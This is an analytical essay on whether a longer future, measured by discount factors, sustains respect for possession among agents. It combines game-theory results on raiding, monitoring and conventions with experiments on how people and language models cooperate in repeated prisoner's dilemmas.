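Skaperdas (2003), in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, argues that economists have overrated the folk theorem for this reason. He says the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, that the cooperative equilibria aren't robust, and that studies applying it usually leave out the institutions they set out to explain. He adds that if long horizons were enough, people wouldn't need courts, constitutions or treaties. This last argument is weaker. People may need courts because they are impatient, deal mostly with strangers, or can't prove who robbed them. Impatience can't be the explanation for agents as patient as these two, though.

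### Endless raiding

Mutual raiding is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Skaperdas considers it more robust than cooperation in many respects, partly because its strategies are simpler and agents are more likely to expect it of each other.

An agent choosing between constant raiding and the trigger strategy has to guess which one its neighbour follows. If the neighbour raids, the agent loses 2 by starting with respect, because it gets 4 instead of 6 in the first period. If the neighbour also starts with respect, the agent gains (8δ − 4) / (1 − δ) compared with raiding. At δ = 0.6 this gain is also 2, so the agent should try respect if it thinks its neighbour is at least 50% likely to do the same. A 6% chance is enough at δ = 0.9, and a 0.5% chance at δ = 0.99. Patience therefore helps a great deal, but not if each agent is certain the other will raid.

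The trigger strategy is also vulnerable to renegotiation. After a raid, both agents would get 10 per period instead of 6 if they ignored it and returned to peace, and a raider that expects this is not deterred. A one-period punishment avoids the problem. The raider leaves its neighbour's goods alone while the neighbour raids it, and then both return to peace. The victim gets 14 in that period, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The raider gains 4 and then loses 6, which deters it if δ is at least 2/3. This threat is more believable than endless raiding, but it requires more patience.

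Patience doesn't make fair terms more likely, either. Skaperdas expects that cooperation, where it emerges, will often be hierarchical, with the stronger side taking a larger share and both sides spending less on arms. He cites James Robinson's review of dictatorships, which suggests that the most predatory rulers of the twentieth century were those who hoped to found dynasties and so had longer horizons.

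### Noisy evidence of raids

So far, we have assumed each agent knows whether the other raided. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's behaviour. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of information. These changes are equivalent if the partners can observe each other perfectly. With imperfect signs, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less cooperation possible when the interest rate is small.

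Suppose two agents share a depot where goods also go missing by accident, so neither can tell from its own stock whether the other has raided. The payoffs of the raid game are now daily averages. A stock check finds nothing missing about once a day while both agents respect each other's goods, but only once every five days while one of them raids. Both agents see these clean reports, and they raid each other for a while after any period without one.

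To deter a raid worth 4 a day, the extra punishment it brings must reduce the raider's payoff by at least 4 a day. If a period without a clean report is ℓ times as likely after a raid as after respect, peaceful agents still lose 4 / (ℓ − 1) a day to punishments, even though neither has raided. The table shows how this loss depends on the time between decisions for agents that hardly discount the future.

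| Time between decisions | No clean report after respect | No clean report after a raid | Daily loss to false alarms | Best daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 61% | 90% | 8.1 | 6 (respect fails) |
| 1 day | 37% | 82% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 days | 14% | 67% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 days | 5% | 55% | 0.4 | 9.6 |

Agents that respond at the end of each period punish each other by mistake more often when periods are shorter, because they have less evidence to go on. With 12-hour periods, the losses from false alarms would exceed the 4 a day that peace is worth, so respect for possession fails however patient the agents are. The earlier argument that fast dealings make impatience unimportant therefore holds only if the agents can see each other's raids.

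The agents can't solve the problem simply by deciding every hour and judging each other every two days. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that players would react to what they learn in the meantime. In the depot, an agent that saw a clean report on the first morning would know it was safe and could raid until the two days were up. Releasing the reports only at the end of each two-day window would remove that opportunity.

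Cooperation also depends on the kind of signal. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that some cooperation can survive frequent decisions if the signal is bad news that arrives suddenly. With an intrusion alarm that goes off five times as often during raids, peaceful agents would lose 4 / (5 − 1) = 1 a day, even if they decided every minute. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that cooperation becomes impossible if information arrives as a continuous noisy stream, players respond quickly, and the stream shows only the players' combined behaviour.

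A cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, first tried to maintain a target price, but when the price fell, the members couldn't tell who had sold too much. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month and agreed that any company that had sold too much would buy from those that had sold too little. Identifying the culprit helps because the culprit can compensate the victims, whereas a price war hurts everyone. For software agents, this favours logs that record who took what over logs that record only what is missing.

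Laboratory evidence fits part of the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had subjects play a repeated market game with noisy prices, and varied how long subjects had to wait before changing output. Quick responses usually make collusion easier, but this advantage disappeared when subjects couldn't observe each other accurately.

### Strangers and new names

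Agents may also rarely meet the same partner twice. If N agents pair off at random every day, any two meet about once every N − 1 days. Suppose only the victim retaliates, so a raider loses 4 each time the two meet again. With the weights from the first section, this threat is enough to deter raiding in groups of up to about 7,300 agents if they discount at 5% a year, and up to about 106 if they discount at 345%. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, makes the general point that a discount factor can be high without being high relative to population size.

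Larger groups can retaliate collectively. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only its own experience. Retaliation spreads by contagion, because an agent that is raided begins to raid everyone it meets, and so do its victims. Among 1,000 agents, raiding would reach most of the group within about 12 days. The first raider would be ahead by about 33 after ten days but would have lost all of that gain after twenty, so an agent does better to respect possession if δ is at least about 0.93.

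Too much patience can weaken this threat. A very patient victim might prefer to accept the loss, because raiding others would speed up a collapse that also hurts the victim. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a shared random signal that ends the punishment can solve this problem. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe contagion as a tool for large groups. Small groups can observe their members accurately and punish or exclude them directly.

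A single faulty agent that always raids would set off the same collapse, and greater patience would not prevent it. Wolitzky argues that when a few players may be irrational, communities need sanctions against particular individuals, which require a lot of information and communication. Similarly, Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if agents carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates them systematically.

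Labels don't work if agents can easily replace them. If an agent could raid today and return tomorrow under a new name with a clean record, it would get 14 a day from respectful partners instead of 10, so it would raid however patient it was. One remedy is to impose dues on newcomers, for example by requiring each to leave its first partner's goods alone while that partner raids it. A raider then gains 4 today and loses 6 tomorrow under its new name, so raiding brings no net gain if δ is at least 2/3. Wolitzky reports Friedman and Resnick's related result that if players sometimes make mistakes, easily replaced pseudonyms limit how well a community can do at any discount factor, though dues can bring it close to that limit.

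Respect for possession also needs honest records, even when names are permanent. Wolitzky describes how eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other, and sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who had rated them badly. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers retaliate this way. Software agents can change names even more easily than sellers can, so a record attached to an agent's company may deter raids better than one attached to its account.

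### Partners who differ in patience

The standard folk theorem assumes that players share one discount factor. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that two players with different factors can both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the less patient one getting more early on and the more patient one getting more later. But some of these trades can't be equilibria, no matter how patient the players are.

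Suppose agent A has a discount factor of 0.99 and agent B has one of 0.4 in the raid game. A could give B 6 units today in return for 1 unit in every later period. Both would prefer this to plain mutual respect, because their discounted average payoffs would be about 10.9 for A and 13.2 for B instead of 10 each. But from tomorrow on, B would average 10.8 by raiding and only 9 by keeping the deal, so it would break the deal. B prefers to receive units early, but only units it has yet to receive give it a reason to keep the deal.

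B would also raid under plain mutual respect, because its discount factor is below 0.5. A can prevent this by paying B 2 units each period for as long as the peace lasts. B then gets 12 and A gets 8, still more than the 6 A would get if they raided each other. The payment B requires rises as its discount factor falls, and below about 1/3 it would exceed the 4 units per period that A gains from peace.

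More patience would therefore help if it were B's, and at a patience of 0.5 B would need no payment. If A were more patient, this would not restrain B but only make A willing to keep paying, as with the tributes that can arise when one side is stronger.

### A known last meeting

As in the earlier example of 100 meetings, restraint unravels if both agents know which meeting will be their last, however patient they are. Software agents may often know this, since sessions have limits and developers announce retirement dates. Hiding the date from both agents would keep the relationship open-ended for them, but their doubts about meeting again would still lower the effective discount factor.

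The unravelling argument also assumes that payoffs stay the same. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, consider players who find cheating less attractive the longer they have cooperated. Suppose every period of mutual respect lowers the gain from a raid by 1, starting from 4. At the fifth meeting, raiding a peaceful neighbour gains nothing, so the agents can respect each other even if that meeting is their last. The threat to end the peace then also deters earlier raids, provided δ is at least about 0.52.

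With only four meetings, a raid at the last one still gains 1, so the agents raid at every meeting, however patient they are. Patience helps here only if the relationship lasts long enough to change what the agents want, and whether software agents would change in this way is an open question.

### Possession as a convention

A rival explanation of property needs neither patience nor repeated dealings. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed contests between animals using the hawk-dove game, in which two contestants want the same prize and each either fights or yields. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the loser of a fight suffers damage of 30. If both fight and each has an even chance of winning, each has an expected payoff of −10. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

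If everyone follows the rule "fight if you already hold the prize, and yield if you don't", an intruder that meets a holder expects −10 from fighting and 0 from yielding, so it yields. The holder expects the intruder to yield, so it loses nothing by being ready to fight. Neither gains by breaking the rule, even if they never meet again. The economist Robert Sugden used similar reasoning to explain how people could come to respect property without a state.

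The opposite rule, under which holders always give way to intruders, is also self-enforcing in this game. Sugden argued that people settle on respect for possession because it is easier to notice and copy, since both sides can usually see who holds a thing. Possession may be less obvious among software agents. Two agents that follow the possession rule will fight if both have access to an account and each believes it is the holder.

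The convention also fails if the prize is worth more than the damage from losing. With a prize of 50, damage of 30 and a 50% chance of winning, an intruder expects to gain 10 from fighting even a holder that is sure to resist. Patience can therefore undermine the convention, because it raises the value of anything that keeps producing. If an asset yields 1 unit a day and losing a fight does 30 units of damage once, the asset is worth more than the damage at daily discount factors above about 0.967. An agent that discounts at 5% a year is far more patient than that and would fight for the asset. If losing instead did 3 units of damage a day forever, patience would raise the damage in proportion to the value of the prize, and the convention would hold at any discount factor.

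Software agents may lose little by fighting. If an attack takes a few minutes of computing and a defeated agent can restart from a backup, even a small prize could be worth more than the damage. Unequal strength also weakens the convention. In the first example, an intruder should fight if its chance of winning is above 75%.

### Peace in a single encounter

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, cite a count of 26 countries out of 196 that have no army, seven of which have treaties with a country that protects them. They ask when two parties could stay unarmed without a protector or any later dealings with each other. In their model, two agents divide their resources between output and arms and choose at the same time whether to declare war. Part of each agent's output is secure, and the winner of a war takes the rest.

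Suppose two agents have 10 units of output each, half of all output is secure, and war destroys 40% of everything. In peace, each agent keeps its 10 units. An agent that secretly bought a token weapon would win all the contested output from its unarmed rival, but it would have only 9 units after the destruction, so neither attacks. If war destroyed only 30%, the attacker would have 10.5 units, and unarmed peace would fail.

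Unequal resources make peace harder. If the agents have 14 and 6 units, and war again destroys 40%, the poorer one could get 7.8 from a surprise attack, so it would not settle for keeping its 6. But once both armed, the poorer one would end up with only about 3.3 and the richer one with 5.7. The richer agent can prevent this by handing over about 2.6 units beforehand, even if the poorer one promises nothing in return. The poorer agent then has no reason to attack, and the richer one keeps about 11.4. But when war destroys too little for even equal agents to keep the peace, no such gift can help.

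Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a similar model in which the two sides can divide contested income according to a norm. If fighting would destroy at least half of the income, an even split without arms can be an equilibrium. If it would destroy only 20% of an income of 100, unarmed peace fails, but peace with small arsenals can be an equilibrium. When the norm divides 20% of the income according to each side's share of the arms and the rest evenly, each side spends 5 on arms and is left with 45. If they fought, each would spend 20 on arms and be left with 20.

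Patience plays no part in either model, because neither has a later period. War remains an equilibrium in both, so each side still has to expect peace from the other. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the two sides can talk before they choose, which software agents could easily do. The condition that war be destructive may be harder for them to meet. A raid that moves computing credits from one account to another destroys almost nothing, so unarmed peace would not be an equilibrium in either model, and the agents would need the threat of later retaliation.

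## How language models and learning agents respond to a longer future

Retaliation can protect an agent's possessions only if its neighbours consider future dealings before raiding. Experimenters test whether players think ahead in this way by keeping a game's payoffs the same and changing the chance that two players meet again. People cooperate more when that chance is higher, though many still defect when steady cooperation would benefit them more. Language models vary far more than people do. Some stop cooperating when few rounds are likely to remain, some cooperate almost regardless of when the game will end, and some defect even in long games.

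### People and uncertain endings

In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó published an experiment in which pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, a die roll after each round determined whether the same pair played another. In others, the pair knew the number of rounds in advance. With a 0.75 chance of another round, a match lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with matches of exactly four rounds.

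*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports how students played the games that the paper later gave to language models. When the number of rounds was fixed, students cooperated in 10% of their choices in one-round matches, 10% in two-round matches and 21% in four-round matches. When the ending was random, they cooperated 9% of the time with no chance of another round, 27% with a chance of 0.5 and 38% with a chance of 0.75. Compared with fixed matches of the same expected length, an uncertain ending nearly tripled cooperation in two-round matches and nearly doubled it in four-round matches.

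In the version that Zheng and colleagues reproduced, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 and the other earned 10. The critical discount factor for a trigger strategy is (100 − 65) / (100 − 35), or about 0.54. At a continuation chance of 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 130 points, while defecting once and then facing permanent defection is worth 135. At 0.75, cooperation is worth 260 and defection 205. People's cooperation had already tripled at 0.5, where defecting was still worth slightly more, and most choices at 0.75 were still defections, so behavior didn't change sharply at the threshold.

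Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed experiments of this kind in 2018. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) concludes from this research that an equilibrium with cooperation is necessary but not sufficient for high cooperation. People's choices also depend on their experience and their beliefs about the other player's strategy. This fits the earlier point that an agent has to guess whether its neighbour will start by respecting property.

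### People who can take from each other

*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that includes production and theft, which a prisoner's dilemma lacks. Each of 76 subjects received an endowment and divided it between income and conflict. If neither player in a pair spent anything on conflict, both kept their endowments. Otherwise, each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total conflict spending, and the winner decided how much of the loser's income to take. If the players meet once and care only about money, each should spend half their endowment on conflict.

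Subjects played ten periods against changing opponents and ten against the same one. Against changing opponents, they spent an average of 63% of their endowment on conflict, rising from 52% in the first period to 72% in the tenth. Spending rose mostly because subjects with a lower chance of winning spent more the next time, while those with a higher chance did not spend less. Winners took 98% of what the loser had left. Against the same opponent, average spending fell to 38%.

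The average for the 38 fixed pairs combines two very different groups. Twenty-five pairs never had a peaceful period and spent 55% of their endowments on conflict, not much less than strangers did. The other 13 spent under 7%, and none of them spent anything from the fourth period until the last. Fighting destroyed only the resources spent on it, so subjects in the peaceful pairs kept about 93% of their endowments on average, compared with 37% among strangers.

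Five of the peaceful pairs began in peace. The rest reached it after fighting, and in each of these pairs one player first stopped spending on conflict, leaving itself open to theft. The pair was at peace in the next period 44% of the time if the winner then took a small share, and 6% of the time if the winner took a large one.

The subjects knew the game would last ten periods, so the unravelling argument predicts conflict in every period. Some peaceful pairs did break down in the last one. If the game had no fixed end, the critical discount factor would be 2/3, because peace gives a player one endowment each period, while a surprise attack gives two endowments once and then half an endowment in each later period of conflict. Lacomba and colleagues didn't vary the chance of another period, so their result shows the effect of facing the same opponent again, not of a longer future. An earlier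 experiment by Durham and colleagues found little evidence that repeated dealings led to lasting peace. Lacomba and colleagues suggest this was because subjects in that experiment had no fully peaceful outcome to settle on and no way to signal restraint after winning.

### Three endings in a tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten programmed strategies, such as always copying the opponent's last move. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The prompt included this chance, the payoffs, the history of the match and an instruction to maximize total score. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them.

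A player earned 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The critical discount factor for a trigger strategy is therefore (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. The table compares the value of steady cooperation with that of defecting against a player that responds to one defection by defecting forever, and gives the cooperation rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

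| Chance the match ends | Chance of another round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini largely followed the theory, cooperating when the future was long enough to make cooperation worthwhile and almost always defecting when it wasn't. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative in the shortest game, where most of its few defections were retaliation. Programs and models that defected exploited it, and it had disappeared from the tournament by the third phase. Gemini went from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

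The models also had to explain each move. In a coded sample from all seven tournaments, which included older models from both companies, Google's models mentioned the length of the game in about 95% of their explanations and OpenAI's in about 76%. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning shaped the choices. Their best evidence comes from the 75% tournament, where Gemini once miscalculated the average length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. A single case can't prove much, but this one is hard to explain if the model chose its move first and made up a reason afterwards.

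Gemini may still have followed a simpler rule, such as defecting whenever the match will probably end after the current round. With these payoffs, that rule gives the same answer as the comparison in the table, but different payoffs could distinguish the two rules. If mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, the critical discount factor would be 0.8. An agent that compared the two values should then defect against an unforgiving player even when the chance of another round is 0.75, while an agent following the simpler rule would keep cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and the surviving opponents changed from phase to phase, which affects the cooperation rates.

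A neighbour's restraint also depends on how its victim reacts, and models react differently. In another tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after its opponent had exploited it and 40% of the time after both had defected. An opponent that always defected against a player with these rates would earn about 3.06 points per round in the long run, slightly more than the 3 from steady cooperation. It would therefore have no selfish reason to cooperate, however patient it was. GPT-4o mini forgave less in the same tournament. Constant defection would have earned about 1.9 points per round against it and about 1.6 against Gemini. The cooperation rates are averages over several kinds of opponent, so Claude might have learned to retaliate against one that always defected.

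### The same odds in different words

Zheng and colleagues gave six models Dal Bó's games, including the instructions about dice and the payments for students. They told each model in the prompt that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles. The models played against each other, and the table shows how often each cooperated.

| Ending | People | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
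|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 round | 10% | 38% | 25% | 22% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no chance of another | 9% | 100% | 63% | 31% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Fixed, 2 rounds | 10% | 25% | 38% | 38% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| Random, 0.5 chance | 27% | 100% | 65% | 48% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| Fixed, 4 rounds | 21% | 31% | 41% | 47% | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| Random, 0.75 chance | 38% | 99% | 66% | 37% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

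The first two rows describe the same game, since the players in each are certain to meet only once. People cooperated equally rarely in both, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time in one and every time in the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a possible future may itself encourage the models to cooperate, whether or not the players can meet again.

Averaged over the models, cooperation rose from 33% to 38% when the chance of another round increased from zero to 0.5, and was still 38% at 0.75. None of the six models cooperated much more at 0.75 than at 0.5, although steady cooperation becomes worthwhile once the chance reaches 0.54. However, each model made only 32 choices in each one-round condition, and the models' opponents included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost never cooperated.

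Those two models are trained to reason before answering, and they almost always defected even with a 0.75 chance of another round. That may have been the right choice, because a player that expects defection should defect however likely the next round is. But their behaviour shows that a better grasp of game theory doesn't by itself lead to cooperation when the future is long.

### A known last round

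A game with an announced last round tests whether an agent cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round cooperation games, which include several prisoner's dilemmas, the prompt stated the number of rounds and labeled the options with neutral letters instead of names such as "cooperate". Affonso notes that people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games.

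Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still did so 56% to 57% of the time in the last. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

These larger Gemini and Claude models played against programmed strategies, so their best replies are easy to calculate. Against a program that cooperates until the other side defects, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting from the start earns 14. Gemini's average pattern is close to the most profitable reply. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection would be correct between two selfish players who each know the other will reason backwards from the end, but against a partner willing to cooperate it earns less than half as much as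 cooperating.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in the last round probably depended on what its opponents had done. It cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth round, these rates would produce 57% in the tenth. It seems to have repaid cooperation even when no rounds remained.

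Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as cooperation valued for its own sake, but allows that the models may not reason backwards from the end. Either way, the announced last round distinguishes the two agents in the earlier example of the departing neighbour. The agent that fears retaliation will raid on the last day, as Gemini did, while the one that dislikes raiding will not. A longer future would do much more to protect someone's possessions from a neighbour like Gemini 3 Pro than from one like Claude Opus 4.6.

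Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and programmed opponent with these models, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results also vary greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A test of one version is therefore a poor guide to how much its successor will cooperate.

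The same model can also behave quite differently in two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, where matches last about ten rounds on average. It cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games of exactly ten rounds. The uncertain ending may explain part of the difference, since people also cooperate more when they don't know which round is the last. But the opponents, the names of the options and some of the games also differed.

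### An ending nobody mentioned

An experiment that leaves out the length of the game does not measure how players respond to a longer future. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected the first release of their study, in which seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could send each other promises. The first release described the game as having a random length with an upper limit that the players knew, and compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward reasoning predicts.

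The transcripts showed that the models were not told when the game would end. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. The models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the fifteenth round. That would be a striking departure from selfish reasoning if they had known when the game would end, but it can be ordinary self-interest when the end is unknown. The payoffs were the same as Payne and Alloui-Cros's, so a trigger strategy works for any player that expects, on average, at least one more round.

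When a repeated game has no announced end, a model's cooperation reflects both how much it cares about later rounds and how many it expects, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could both cooperate throughout such a game, which would hide the difference in how they play a known last round.

The audit also found that a limit on answer length made some models return nothing, and that the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In the totals, these moves looked like the models' choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore report cooperation from valid answers only.

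### Planning beyond the next round

A model may fail to cooperate because it looks only one round ahead, even if it would value the later rounds. Kang tested this by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each earned 3 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player lost 5. The first 200 rounds were certain, and after that the game continued to each further round with probability 0.75. The critical discount factor for a trigger strategy is 0.4, so cooperation could be worthwhile in every round.

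The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. Each player was to cooperate, retaliate for three rounds if the other exploited it, and then return to cooperation. Kang compared three ways of choosing a move:

- **Direct choice.** The model picked its move with its usual reasoning turned off.
- **Predict, then act.** The model first predicted the other player's next move and then chose its own.
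- **Planning.** The model judged which strategy the other player was following, and the software then simulated different plans against that strategy and chose one that did well over the later rounds.

In rounds 190 to 200, the pairs followed the cooperative path 0% of the time with direct choice, 0% with prediction and 99.5% with planning. Prediction fails when a model considers only the immediate payoff. If it predicts that its partner will cooperate, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, so it defects. Its partner does the same, and both end up with 0.

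When the prompt left out the payoffs and the players had to learn them from noisy results, planning still produced the cooperative path 73% of the time, compared with 15% for prediction and 0% for direct choice. Kang also proves that, under certain conditions, agents that learn each other's strategies and plan well against them end up close to an equilibrium. Constant raiding is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't show that such agents will respect each other's possessions. The high cooperation rates also depended on the prompt, which named the cooperative strategy and told each player to expect it.

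The planning comes from the procedure around the model as much as from the model itself. If a developer cut the simulation off after one round, the agent would defect again. The same underlying model can therefore produce a patient or an impatient agent, as it can when an overseer adds its estimate of later payoffs.

### Discount factors in learning agents

Developers can vary a learning agent's patience by setting its discount factor, without describing patience in a prompt. Affonso recounts that in 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning agents can learn to charge collusive prices without being programmed to. These high prices are a kind of mutual restraint, since each seller gives up the gain from undercutting the other. Kang adds that in 2024 Stephanie Assad and colleagues linked pricing software at German petrol stations to higher margins in concentrated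 markets.

The discount factor can matter only if the agent's present action affects what it faces later. A Q-learner estimates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If it can't observe the past, the next situation looks the same whether it raids or not, so the discounted future adds the same amount to both estimates. In the basic raid game, the estimate for raiding is then higher by 4 or 2, and a learner with accurate estimates raids even with a discount factor of 0.99.

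A learner that remembers the last round can do better. Suppose its neighbour copies the learner's previous move. The learner can respect the neighbour's goods every time, raid every time, or alternate between raiding and accepting retaliation. The table gives the value of each plan.

| Discount factor | Always respect | Alternate | Always raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
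| 0.6 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 92.6 | 68.0 |

As the future grows longer, the learner's best strategy changes from constant raiding to alternating between raiding and respect at a discount factor of 0.25, and then to constant respect at 2/3. The threshold for respect is higher than the 0.5 that a trigger strategy requires, because the neighbour forgives as soon as the learner has accepted one raid.

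Two learners that adapt to each other are harder to predict. A learner that tries respect while its neighbour is raiding gets 4 instead of 6 and may conclude that raiding is better, although respect might have been better if both had tried it for longer. Learners also usually try random actions now and then, and the neighbour can't tell a random raid from a deliberate one. If two agents copy each other's last move and each occasionally makes a random mistake, they average 8.5 per period in the long run instead of 10, however rare the mistakes are. More patience would not raise this average. The agents would need to forgive some raids, though less readily than Claude 3 Haiku did.

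### From the dilemma to possessions

None of these five studies of language models varied the chance of meeting again in a game where one agent could take what another had produced. The prisoner's dilemma is relevant to the basic raid game because it has the same incentive to cheat a partner that will retaliate later, but it leaves out several things that matter to property.

The reward for defecting is fixed in Payne and Alloui-Cros's game, but an agent that raids a neighbour after years of saving could take far more than one period's output. If defecting against a cooperator earned 25 instead of 5, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.5 to about 0.92. A trigger strategy would then fail to sustain cooperation even with only a 10% chance of the game ending after each round. Gemini's cooperation in the original game is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a neighbour with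 a large stockpile.

The players also can't buy weapons or weaken each other. Allowing either could reverse the effect of a longer future. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where losers couldn't return, people chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue.

The wording of a task may matter as well. A model that picks the letter J or F to maximize its score might still refuse to empty another agent's account, because its training discouraged theft. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them on a large scale. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a new description raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to between 65% and 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

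These experiments vary the number of rounds or the chance of another round, but not the delay between rounds. The next round follows within moments, so a model that cared little about next year could behave exactly like one that cared a great deal. The results therefore bear on how models respond to the chance of meeting again, but hardly at all on their pure time preference.

A more direct experiment would give language models the game that Lacomba and colleagues used with people, and raise the chance of another period from 0.4 to 0.9. The critical discount factor for peace in this game is 2/3, so an agent that weighs the future correctly should spend heavily on conflict at 0.4 and be able to sustain peace at 0.9. A second version would let the winner remove the loser for good, with the payoffs from McBride and Skaperdas's model. War becomes the better choice above 0.5 in that version, so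 the same agent should settle at 0.4 and fight at 0.9. An agent that has only learned to associate long games with cooperation would become more peaceful in both versions.
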